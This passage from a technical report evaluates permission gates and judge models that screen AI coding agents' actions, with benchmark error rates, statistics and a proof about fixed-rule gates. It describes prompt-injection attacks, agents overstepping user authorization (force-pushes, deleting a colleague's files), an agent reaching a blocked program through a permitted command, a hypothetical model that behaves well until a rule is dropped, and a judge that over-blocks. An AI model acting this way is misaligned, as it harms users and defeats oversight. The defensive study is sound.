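Whether this is a good tradeoff depends on how rare dangerous actions are. Suppose 10 of 10,000 proposed actions are dangerous. On average, the filter alone would block about 850 acceptable actions and miss fewer than one dangerous action, while both stages together would block about 40 and miss between one and two. Few developers would tolerate 850 interruptions to stop one more dangerous action, though a bank moving money might.

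If errors are independent, a false-block rate of 0.4 percent gives a session with 100 checked calls a 33 percent chance of at least one false block. This is a reason to let the agent continue after a refusal, so that a false block loses one attempt instead of the whole task.

Anthropic calls the 17 percent miss rate "the honest number", though 52 cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a miss rate of 81 percent on deliberately ambiguous requests, partly because many of the changes were file edits, which the judge does not review.

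In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but accepted something in the conversation as consent when it didn't cover the action. In one case, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to force-push. In others, it relied on the user's earlier approval of one similar action. Anthropic tried rewording the judge's instructions, but no version helped more than it hurt. The judge is therefore weakest at determining what the user authorized, which was the reason for using a judge.

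### Hardening with Apollo Research

Anthropic later worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to find the judge's weak points. Over two weeks, Apollo inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks and withheld another. Anthropic then strengthened the judge, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

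Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. The set Apollo kept back is the better evidence, because Anthropic couldn't adjust the judge to those attacks. On that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught.

Neither rate is comparable with the 17 percent from March. Apollo designed its attacks to be malicious, but the 52 earlier cases came from agents that were trying to help. An attack that sends secrets to a stranger may be easier to recognize than an overreach that resembles what the user wanted.

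The added facts are about the project itself, so they can help the judge without exposing it to the agent's arguments. Before a command such as `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes, the judge now receives the project's current status and can consider whether any work would be lost.

### Auto mode and human approval

Anthropic published a comparison of auto mode with human approval in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave auto mode the same commands.

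The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), and auto mode stopped 937 (89 percent). Auto mode stopped 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers stopped 6 that auto mode allowed. Both therefore stopped the same 137 commands (937 − 800), and neither stopped the remaining 110.

| | People stopped it | People approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
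| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The table also shows that these testers would have added little as a second check. If they had reviewed only the commands auto mode allowed, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. If the testers had stopped auto mode's 116 misses at the same rate as commands overall, they would have stopped about 16 of them. They stopped 6, so the commands auto mode missed were probably harder for people too.

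Testers' attention also fell as sessions went on. They stopped about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

The study is good evidence that people routinely overlook even obvious dangers when they approve commands, but weaker evidence of how often this happens in real work. The testers used an environment built for the study and had no code or customers of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than an engineer whose company's database is at risk. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The size of the net effect is unknown.

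The commands were also clearly dangerous, unlike the ambiguous cases of consent that produced most of the misses in March. The comparison included only dangerous commands, so a judge that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Interpreting the result therefore also requires a false-block rate from other data.

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Unlike the tester study, this one covered real projects. But users had chosen their own mode, and people who approve actions by hand may do riskier work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how common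 harm is overall.

Auto mode has since become the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works in a sandbox, where it can run commands and edit files in the user's workspace but can't reach the network or change files elsewhere. When it needs to do something outside those limits, it has to ask permission. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a feature that sends these requests to a second Codex agent instead of the user. The second agent doesn't review actions the sandbox already permits.

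Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and went ahead without review.
- 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7.
- After 4 of the 7 refusals, the agent continued by a safer route. After the other 3, it stopped and asked the user.

With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. With Auto-review, only 3 did, which is 240 times fewer in this sample, a figure the researchers round to about 200. The ratios depend on how a company sets up its sandbox. If the sandbox blocks routine work, the reviewer receives many more requests.

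The reviewer approved 99.1 percent of a sample of requests that users had approved in March 2026. If the users were right to approve all of them, the reviewer wrongly refused the other 0.9 percent. But people approve prompts readily, so some of those refusals may have been correct.

Dangerous actions are rare in OpenAI's own traffic, so Trębacz and colleagues used artificial cases to measure misses. They report recall, the share of dangerous cases that the reviewer refused. The miss rate is 100% minus recall.

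| Type of threat | Recall | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers or irreversible operations | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| Planted instructions to run outside code, reveal secrets or upload data | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Planted instructions of all types, including deletion and data tampering | 90.2% | 9.8% |
| Harder cases from MonitoringBench, a benchmark of agent runs | 96.1% | 3.9% |

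The 99.3 percent figure covers only three kinds of attack. When the test included deletion and tampering, recall fell by nine points. Trębacz and colleagues attribute most of the extra misses to cases that weren't serious enough to refuse, and say that researchers often agreed with the reviewer. The MonitoringBench figure is based on an easier standard than the others, since a run counts as caught if the reviewer would have refused any action in it.

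Each refusal includes the reason and an instruction to the agent not to seek the same result by other means. Codex stops the current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews. The user can override a refusal, but the override covers only one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer checks the retry and can refuse it again.

OpenAI (2026) combines the reviewer with fixed rules and a network policy in its own work. The rules let harmless commands through and can block dangerous ones, and the network policy forbids some web domains. The reviewer handles the cases in between. It can approve low-risk actions, but it needs enough evidence of the user's authorization to approve high-risk ones. Trębacz and colleagues found in attack tests that the reviewer could be misled into approving commands, and they warn against treating it as protection from a model that hides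 its intent.

### Google's semantic governance policies

Auto mode and Auto-review belong to particular coding agents, while Google offers a judge for agents that companies build themselves. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in November that the feature was in Preview, a stage before general release.

A company writes its rules in plain English, and a language model applies them without translating them into code. The model checks each tool call against both the user's request and the company's rules. The call has to pass both checks, although the company can turn off the one against the user's request.

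Google's example is a finance team's agent that can search files, send email and delete drafts. One rule says that unreleased quarterly results may go only to the company's own addresses. The judge handles three cases as follows:

- The agent emails the results to the company's controller. The call passes.
- The agent emails them to an outside investor. The judge refuses under the rule about results.
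- The agent reads a document with hidden text that tells it to delete a folder of drafts. No rule mentions deletion, but the user never asked for it, so the judge refuses.

The check happens at a gateway between the agent and its model. When the model's reply contains a tool call, the gateway sends the call to the judge with the user's request, the chat history, the list of tools and the rules. If the judge rejects the call, the gateway replaces it with a message giving the reason, so the harness never receives the call. Google Cloud's *Overview* says the system reads the formats of several model providers, including Anthropic and Mistral, so a company can keep the same policies when it changes models. The company still has to measure the judge's error rates again after the change.

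The gateway doesn't check streamed replies, which a model sends piece by piece as it writes them. A company that wants complete mediation has to turn off streaming for its agents or block their tools from acting on streamed calls.

The judge also needs the facts that a rule depends on. The rule about quarterly results applies only until the company announces its earnings, so the company has to put the announcement date in the agent's instructions.

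Google Cloud suggests using the policies for refund limits as well, such as refusing automatic refunds above $75. A fixed rule on the amount would do this more reliably. A judge is more useful for deciding whether an email contains unreleased results, since no argument in the tool call indicates this. Deepti Sehrawat, a Google engineer quoted by Pogorelec, notes that verdicts may vary. She recommends a trial run that records the judge's verdicts without enforcing them before a company lets it block anything.

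### What each judge reads and when it runs

The three systems differ most in which actions reach the judge and in how much of the agent's text it reads.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review | Semantic governance policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the judge runs | Before an action that no earlier tier has allowed | When the agent asks to go beyond its sandbox | After the model replies, before the harness receives the call |
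| What it reads from the user | Messages and the project's instruction file | Messages | The current request and earlier conversation |
| What it reads from the agent | Tool calls only | Visible messages, tool calls and relevant tool results | Proposed tool calls and the chat history |
| Where its rules come from | Built-in defaults that users and companies can extend | A default policy that users and companies can change | The company's own rules, plus the check on user intent |
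| What it never checks | File reads, edits inside the project and commands approved in advance | Anything the sandbox permits | Streamed replies |

In auto mode, for example, a command that deletes every file in the user's workspace goes to the judge because it is a shell command. In Codex, the same command stays within the sandbox, so the reviewer never receives it. A command that uploads a report to an outside website would normally go to the second model in both systems.

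Auto-review's judge can read tool results and make read-only checks of its own, though it rarely does. It could confirm that job abc123 appeared in a list of the user's jobs, which auto mode's judge can't do. But an instruction planted in a tool result can also reach the judge, and might mislead both it and the agent.

No published test runs both judges on the same agent and the same cases, so none shows which approach is better. The closest is a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios containing planted instructions. No attempt succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex under Auto-review.

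Most of that gap comes from the agents. With all permission checks off, the attacks succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. Against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, they succeeded 19.03 percent of the time. Auto-review reduced this by more than two-thirds, though the sandbox may account for part of the reduction. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of AI agents, welcomed Anthropic's result but wanted more independent confirmation.

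### Judging effects instead of commands

A judge that reads only a command may lack the information it needs, however capable it is. Suppose a user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. A project file called the Makefile determines what this command deletes, which could be just temporary files or the source code and its history. The request and the command are the same either way, so a judge that reads nothing else can't tell the two cases apart.

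*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that runs an agent's command before judging it. Caper saves a copy of the agent's isolated environment, runs the command in that environment with the network off and records its effects. A judge model then receives the user's task, the conversation, the command and a short report of those effects. If the judge allows the command, Caper keeps the result. If not, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why the command was rejected.

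To test this, the researchers wrote 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They gave the same judge model different information:

| What the judge received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
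| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a report of the actual effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the report of actual effects, the judge could prevent harm only by blocking most of the safe tasks too. This fits the theorem from *What Can Be Enforced?* that a judge's information limits how far it can reduce both kinds of error. A prediction made the judge more cautious but no better at recognizing the safe twins. With the report, the judge made almost no false blocks but allowed slightly more harm than it did with predictions.

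The researchers also ran auto mode on these tasks, with an OpenAI model as the judge instead of Anthropic's own. Harm occurred in 62.7 percent of the dangerous tasks. When they replaced the judge with Caper, using the same model, the rate fell to 6.9 percent. The tasks favour Caper, since Wu and colleagues built them around harm that a command's text doesn't reveal. On SABER, a broader benchmark of coding tasks, the rate fell from 14.8 to 10.0 percent.

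Caper takes a median of 3.2 seconds to reach a verdict, about the same as the judge without a report, and the trial run adds about half a second to each allowed command. Restoring the copy undoes changes to local files but can't recall a message that has left the machine, so the trial runs without a network. A tool could behave well during the trial and cause harm later, or split the damage among several commands that each look harmless. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who uses either tactic.

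## Testing a gate and reading its error rates

When a harmful action takes effect despite a gate, it may have bypassed the gate, the policy may have had no rule against it, or a judge model may have wrongly approved it. An overall miss rate combines these failures, but each needs a different fix. A company learns more if it starts with the simplest test and adds one possible cause of failure at a time.

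### The test procedure

The shop with the refund tool could test its gate in six steps:

1. Check coverage. As in the last step of the placement procedure, a tester attempts a forbidden refund on a test order by every route to the payment provider, then reads the provider's own records. The gate fails if money moved or if its log has no entry for the attempt.
2. Test each rule alone. With the other rules off, the tester sends one call that barely complies and one that barely doesn't. For the rule on staff approval, these could be refunds of $100.00 and $100.01. A wrong verdict on either is a failure. If all the rules were on, another rule might refuse the bad call and hide the mistake.
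3. Replay logged actions without blocking. The gate gives verdicts on a month of recorded actions, and staff read the ones it would have stopped. The usual sign of failure is a cluster of refusals on routine refunds.
4. Run labelled dangerous actions. Staff collect actions that the gate should stop and count how many it allows. If the misses share a tool or a type of request, the policy probably lacks a rule or the gate lacks a record.
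5. Bring in testers who adapt. People who didn't build the gate try to get a forbidden refund through, and they change their approach after each refusal. The gate fails if a refund takes effect. The repair fails if it stops that attempt but not a similar one.
6. Repeat the tests whenever the model, the tools or the policy changes. Any large change in an error rate needs an explanation, even an improvement, because a gate that refuses almost everything also has a low miss rate.

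The first step relies on the provider's records because a gate's log contains its decisions but not their effects. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested a coding agent on tasks that included uploading a report to an approved service. With a restrictive sandbox, they observed no harm from attacks, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another. They then let a program outside the sandbox deliver approved requests. The uploads worked again, but so did attacks that added a secret to the report, because the rule checked only the destination. A log would have shown an approved request to an approved address. They found the leaks by reading what the service had received.

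The test cases in *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) are a useful model for the second step. They include calls to permitted tools in which an amount, a resource or the current state breaks the policy, so a gate can't pass by checking only the tool's name. Testing each rule separately also shows which ones are bad. In the airline experiment described earlier, all of the cancellation gate's refusals were right, but only 5 percent of the baggage gate's were.

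Replay measures how often the gate blocks actions. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) warns that neither this block rate nor the number of disagreements between a trial policy and the active one measures errors, since the active policy may be wrong too. To measure errors, someone has to decide the right verdict for at least a sample of actions. The sample should include actions the gate allowed, because any misses will be among them.

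A gate's test set should pair each dangerous action with an acceptable one that is as similar as possible. *SudoBench* (2026) tests AI models on such pairs and gives credit only if the model carries out the authorized request and refuses the unauthorized one. When the models had no information about authorization, the two requests looked identical to them. They carried out both in 55.2 percent of pairs, refused both in 34.4 percent, and got both right in only 5.8 percent. A test with only the unauthorized requests would have scored the same models at 40 percent.

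### How many blocks are right

A low false-block rate doesn't mean that most blocks are right. Take the earlier example of 10,000 proposed actions, ten of them dangerous, and the rates that Anthropic published for auto mode in March, 17 percent misses and 0.4 percent false blocks. On average, the gate would produce these results:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 8.3 | 1.7 | 10 |
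| Acceptable | 40 | 9,950 | 9,990 |

Only 8.3 of the 48.3 blocks, or about one in six, are right. In general, if π is the share of proposed actions that are dangerous, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-block rate, the share of blocks that are right is

π(1 − *m*) / [π(1 − *m*) + (1 − π)*f*]

The example is only an illustration, because Anthropic measured the two rates on different sets of actions. The share of dangerous actions is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

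| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 100 | 68% |

Security researchers know this effect from intrusion detection, where software looks for rare attacks in a large volume of ordinary activity. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems. In the example, too, eliminating every miss would raise the share of blocks that are correct only from 17 to 20 percent, while halving the false-block rate would raise it to 29 percent.

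Published figures for agent monitors are often based on a high rate of bad behaviour. *StepShield* (2026) reports a judge model that detects 95.4 percent of rogue cases and raises false alarms on 5.6 percent of the others. In its test set, 8.1 percent of cases are rogue, so about 60 percent of alerts are correct. If only one case in a thousand were rogue, less than 2 percent of the same judge's alerts would be correct. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) also uses a rate of 8 percent, taken from the share of user requests that are malicious, and acknowledges that this is only a stand-in for how often models misbehave.

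How much wrong blocks matter depends on who has to deal with them. If the agent receives the refusal and finds another way to do its work, five wrong blocks for each right one may be acceptable in exchange for stopping eight dangerous actions. If each block goes to a person, she could get used to approving everything at the same ratio, as happened with permission prompts.

### What a small sample can show

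Anthropic's miss rate of 17 percent comes from only 52 actions, so it represents about nine misses. A different 52 actions from the same source could easily have produced six or thirteen. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of cases and *z* = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, its limits are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

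For nine misses in 52, the interval runs from about 9 to 30 percent. In the example with ten dangerous actions, the gate might miss anywhere from one to three on average. The share of blocks that are correct would fall only from about 18 to 15 percent across that range, because it depends mainly on the number of false blocks.

A more familiar formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 7 to 28 percent. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that such intervals are too narrow for small tests. With 100 questions, the 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. The formula fails when a gate makes no mistakes in a test, because it gives an interval from zero to zero, and ten trials without a mistake don't prove that the gate never fails. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian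 one.

Zero failures do support a limited conclusion. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives an upper limit for *m*:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If a gate misses nothing in 52 trials, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. With 300 trials the limit is 1 percent, and a company would need about 3,000 trials without a miss to claim a rate below 0.1 percent.

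Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. The thoroughness of the search matters for gates too. In one of Singh and Srinivasa's experiments, the program that checked for leaked secrets missed three disclosures, which the researchers found only when they decoded the messages afterwards.

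The trials must also be independent. In the Trajectory Labs test that Anthropic commissioned, each Claude model in auto mode withstood all 720 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the upper limit for each model would be 0.4 percent. But the test made ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios, and an attack that fails once will probably fail again. If all ten attempts at a scenario had the same result, there would be only 72 independent trials and the limit would be about 4 percent. The right figure is probably between the two. It applies only to scenarios like those in the test, and to the agent and the gate together.

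### *Measuring the Permission Gate*

In April 2026, Ji and colleagues published an independent test of auto mode that found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic's 17 percent. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of work: cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files from software builds or experiments. The requests made the user's aim clear but deliberately left the target, the possible extent of the damage or the level of risk uncertain. The agent made 253 changes, and auto mode allowed 81.0 percent of those that exceeded the intended scope. The 95 percent interval runs from 73.8 to 87.4 percent, so chance can't explain the difference.

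Of the 253 changes, 36.8 percent were edits inside the project folder, which never reach auto mode's judge. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the paper's overall counts. Combined with the paper's separate rates for actions that reached the judge, they imply this breakdown:

| | Out of scope, blocked | Out of scope, allowed | Acceptable, blocked | Acceptable, allowed |
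|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions the judge reviewed (160) | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
| File edits it never received (93) | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |
| Total (253) | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

File edits account for 51 of the 115 misses. The miss rate was highest, at 92.9 percent, when the agent had to delete old files. Agents often edited the files that recorded the system's state if the expected command wasn't available. A coverage test would have found this gap before anyone measured the judge.

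The judge also performed poorly on the actions it did review, missing 70.3 percent of the out-of-scope ones. It blocked 27 of 91 out-of-scope actions (30 percent) and 22 of 69 acceptable ones (32 percent), so on these requests a block was no useful evidence that an action was out of scope.

Anthropic's figure and this one can both be right because they describe different sets of actions. Anthropic's 52 actions came from real sessions in which a person had noticed something wrong, while Ji and colleagues chose requests whose limits were hard to determine. They say their result reflects a different workload and does not contradict Anthropic's. Their overall rate also includes edits that the judge never received.

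Neither figure predicts the miss rate for a particular company. Anthropic's sample includes only overreach that someone noticed. Unnoticed overreach may also be harder for a judge to recognize, so that figure may be too low. The figure from the ambiguous requests is probably too high, since many real requests name their target.

### Rules missing from the request

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same 128 tasks in a later study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, to find out why judges miss so much. They ran newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, along with Alibaba's Qwen Code, and labelled each action by comparing its targets with the benchmark's list of permitted targets. The judges allowed 54 percent of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80 percent in Qwen Code and 93 percent in Codex. Each judge reviewed its own agent's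 actions, so these figures can't be used to rank the products.

Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any earlier tool output. In one case, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't include that limit, and the judge approved deleting a colleague's files.

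Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating its limits, such as whose files the agent could delete. They resubmitted the recorded actions to the judges without carrying them out:

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
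| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell in all three products, although the drop in Codex's false blocks could be chance. Most of the original misses therefore came from missing information about what the user permitted. The judges could still have avoided some of them, since a cautious gate could hold an irreversible deletion and ask whose files the user meant. The improvement may be smaller in practice, because the added sentences came from the benchmark's answers and so were always complete and correct. A real user might forget the same rule again.

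Some of the remaining misses had a different cause. Codex's judge rates both the user's authorization for an action and the action's risk. In one run with the limits stated, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorization rating. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. The miss rate alone doesn't show that the judge recognized these 16 actions as unauthorized and approved them anyway, so testers should also read its reasons.

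The study also shows why one pass over a test set isn't enough. Claude Code's judge reviewed the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times under the original requests and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. A company that made a small change between two such passes could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the change.

Replacing the judge with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, reduced misses from 10 of 24 to 1, but this result was even more misleading. The new model had declined to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second, reasoning stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when its judge returns no verdict. On a separate set of 224 acceptable actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134, an increase that would not have shown up in a test that measured only misses.

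Stating the limits also changed what the agents proposed. Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks with each product, and no agent proposed an out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs. Claude Code left the system in the correct final state in 94 percent of tasks, up from 25 percent. These runs can't be used to measure the judges' miss rate because they contained no out-of-scope proposals.

### Protection gained and tasks lost

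Replaying single actions doesn't show whether an agent can still finish its work behind a gate. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 23 coding tasks in six harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Each task's environment contained misleading material that encouraged the agent to do something unauthorized, but the agent could always finish without doing it. Automatic checks tested separately whether the work was right and whether the unauthorized effects had occurred. All 2,500 trials used the same model, GLM-5.2.

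The table shows the share of attack checks and task checks that succeeded with each protection off and then on. It includes only harnesses that Zhu and colleagues could test both ways.

| Protection | Harnesses | Attack effects, off → on | Task checks passed, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of permission requests by a second model | 6 | 95.6% → 29.2% | 95.4% → 77.1% |
| Network isolation | 6 | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
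| Read-only mode | 6 | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| List of permitted commands | 6 | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| List of forbidden commands | 4 | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Limits on outside tools | 6 | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
| Limits on file locations | 4 | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Marking the project as untrusted | 5 | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |
| Filter for planted instructions | 1 | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |

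Protection interfered heavily with tasks that needed the same capability as the attack. Network isolation caused 162 more task checks to fail, and 161 of those checks required the network. In one task, the agent had to install a software package from an online registry, and the installation also sent data to an attacker. Isolation stopped both the installation and the data transfer. A gate that distinguished the registry from the attacker's address might have stopped only the transfer.

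The list of forbidden commands improved the agents' work, partly because it blocked some attacks that would have damaged that work. In one task, the misleading material led agents to copy a secret key into their reports, which made the reports invalid. Blocking the copy kept the reports valid.

Some averages describe none of the harnesses well. Limits on file locations reduced the rate of attack effects from 100 percent to zero in Codex and from 90 percent to zero in gptme, but left it at 97.5 percent in Claude Code. The 20-point loss from marking a project as untrusted came entirely from Gemini CLI, which would not start in any of its 40 trials. The other four harnesses still passed every task check, and their rate of attack effects fell from 75.8 to 50.4 percent.

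Half of the attack effects still occurred with the list of permitted commands in force. In one trial, Qwen Code blocked an unauthorized program, but the agent then ran it through a permitted command. The agent passed every task check in that trial and caused every attack effect that the benchmark measured. In another trial, it finished the same task without running the program. Zhu and colleagues recommend testing other ways to reach each protected operation and repeating the tests after any change to permissions or to how the harness routes tool calls.

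The rows can't be used to rank the protections, because each protection was tested on different tasks. Read-only mode, for example, had few attack effects to prevent. The samples are less informative than their size suggests, since all 240 attack checks behind each network figure came from repeated trials of only two tasks. Every environment contained an attack, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often these protections interrupt ordinary work. A different model might also give different results.

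### Testers who adapt

A person who wants a forbidden action to go through can study each refusal and try something else, but a fixed set of test cases can't adapt this way. A gate may therefore do well on the fixed set and still have a weakness that a patient tester would find. An adaptive test, in which testers change their attempts in response to refusals, is useful mainly for finding such weaknesses. The testers' success rate depends on who they are, how long they work and what they know about the policy, so a company that reports the rate should report these too.

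The company should also withhold some of the successful attacks from the developers who repair the gate, as Apollo Research did in its work on auto mode. If the repaired gate stops the attacks the developers studied but few of the withheld ones, the repair has not fixed the underlying weakness.

An adaptive tester can also find a problem that a large fixed test missed. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, a researcher named Rehberger published an attack in August 2026 that worked against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode in three of five runs. Trajectory Labs had not included this attack in its scenarios, so the two results are consistent. One success is enough to show that the attack can work, but five runs are too few to estimate how often it does, since the Wilson interval is 23 to 88 percent.

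If adaptive testers find nothing, the 3/*n* rule doesn't apply. It assumes that the trials are a random sample of the cases the gate will face, and nobody can randomly sample future attacks.

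## What can be promised when the model's inner state is unknown

A test covers only the attacks that somebody tried. A proof can also cover attacks that nobody has thought of, as long as it assumes nothing about the agent. For a gate with fixed rules, such a proof exists and is short. It needs four conditions:

1. Every action with an outside effect passes the gate, and takes effect only as the gate allowed it.
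2. The gate is intact, so it applies the policy that its owner installed.
3. The gate's facts are true. The trace, including the results of the gate's own lookups, matches the world when the action takes effect.
4. The rule is decidable from the trace, which means the gate can always compute whether the trace would still comply after the proposed action.

If all four conditions hold, no trace breaks the rule, whatever the model is. This guarantee applies only to safety properties, which are the rules Schneider showed a monitor can enforce, and it excludes any that an agent can break by doing nothing.

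### The proof

Let *R* be the set of traces that comply with the rule, *h* the trace so far and *a* the proposed action. The gate allows *a* exactly when *ha*, the trace with *a* added, is in *R*. The proof is by induction over the agent's steps.

- **Start.** Before the agent acts, the trace is empty and breaks no rule.
- **Next step.** Suppose *h* complies and the agent proposes *a*. If the gate refuses or holds *a*, nothing takes effect and the trace is still *h*. If the gate allows *a*, it has computed that *ha* complies. Its facts are true, so this answer describes what really happens, and no other action can have slipped in unchecked. The new trace therefore complies too.

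Every trace therefore complies at every step. The proof doesn't depend on why the agent proposed *a*, so it applies equally to a model that misread the request, one that is following a planted instruction and one that is deliberately trying to steal. If a customer paid the shop $80, an agent could propose any number of random refunds on that order and the total refunded would never exceed $80.

In *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) prove a version of this for agents that test websites for security holes, and check the core of the proof in the proof language Lean. In their example, the agent may send only two kinds of read request, only to a client's sites, and at most 10,000 in total. One of those sites redirects the agent to a similar address outside the permitted set, and a page contains a hidden instruction to send the findings to an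 attacker. The gate refuses both requests because of their destinations. *Secure-CUA* (2026) uses a similar induction for agents that operate a computer, against an attacker who can adapt to what the agent does.

### When a condition fails

Each condition supports a different part of the proof:

| Condition that fails | Example in the shop | What goes wrong in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Every action passes the gate | The agent finds a payment token and contacts the provider directly | An effect occurs that the gate never checked |
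| The gate is intact | The agent edits the file that contains the refund cap | "Allowed" no longer means "complies" |
| The facts are true | A refund goes through, but the connection drops and the gate records a failure | The gate checks a history that didn't happen |
| The rule is decidable | The rule permits refunds only to honest customers | The gate can't compute a verdict |

The first failure can go unnoticed. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) points out that if an effect can occur through an unobserved route, records of the normal route look the same whether or not anyone used the unobserved one. A clean gate log is therefore no evidence that the first condition holds, which is another reason to check the payment provider's records.

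The facts used in a check must be current as well as true. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) requires a fresh check when an action runs, as He and Yu do. Its guarantee doesn't cover malicious code inside a permitted tool. If the shop's refund tool secretly made a second payment with every refund, the gate would check the call correctly and the shop would still lose money.

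Rules about where information came from need further conditions. For example, the earlier rule forbids the agent from sending anything outside after it reads a merger file. If the agent saves notes on the file to long-term memory and a new session starts in the clean state, the gate's record is wrong from the first step. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* therefore requires a new session to clear everything the model retains from untrusted content. It also warns that a calendar isn't a trusted source if outsiders can send invitations to it.

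When a rule isn't decidable, the gate can refuse every doubtful case or send it to a judge model. With a judge, the promise becomes a measured error rate. David and colleagues show that no program can determine in general whether a new tool will ever attempt a forbidden action. The gate doesn't need to predict this, because it only has to decide whether to allow each action when the tool attempts it.

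### Two models with the same history

The same reasoning that makes the promise independent of the model also prevents the gate from learning much about the model. Suppose the shop might be running either of two models. Model A aims to settle complaints fairly. Model B aims to behave well until the shop drops the rule on staff approval, and then to send large refunds to an accomplice. So far both have produced the same trace, and both now propose a $50 refund to the card that paid. The gate *g* computes its verdict from the proposed action and the trace, so

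if *a*_A = *a*_B and *h*_A = *h*_B, then *g*(*a*_A, *h*_A) = *g*(*a*_B, *h*_B)

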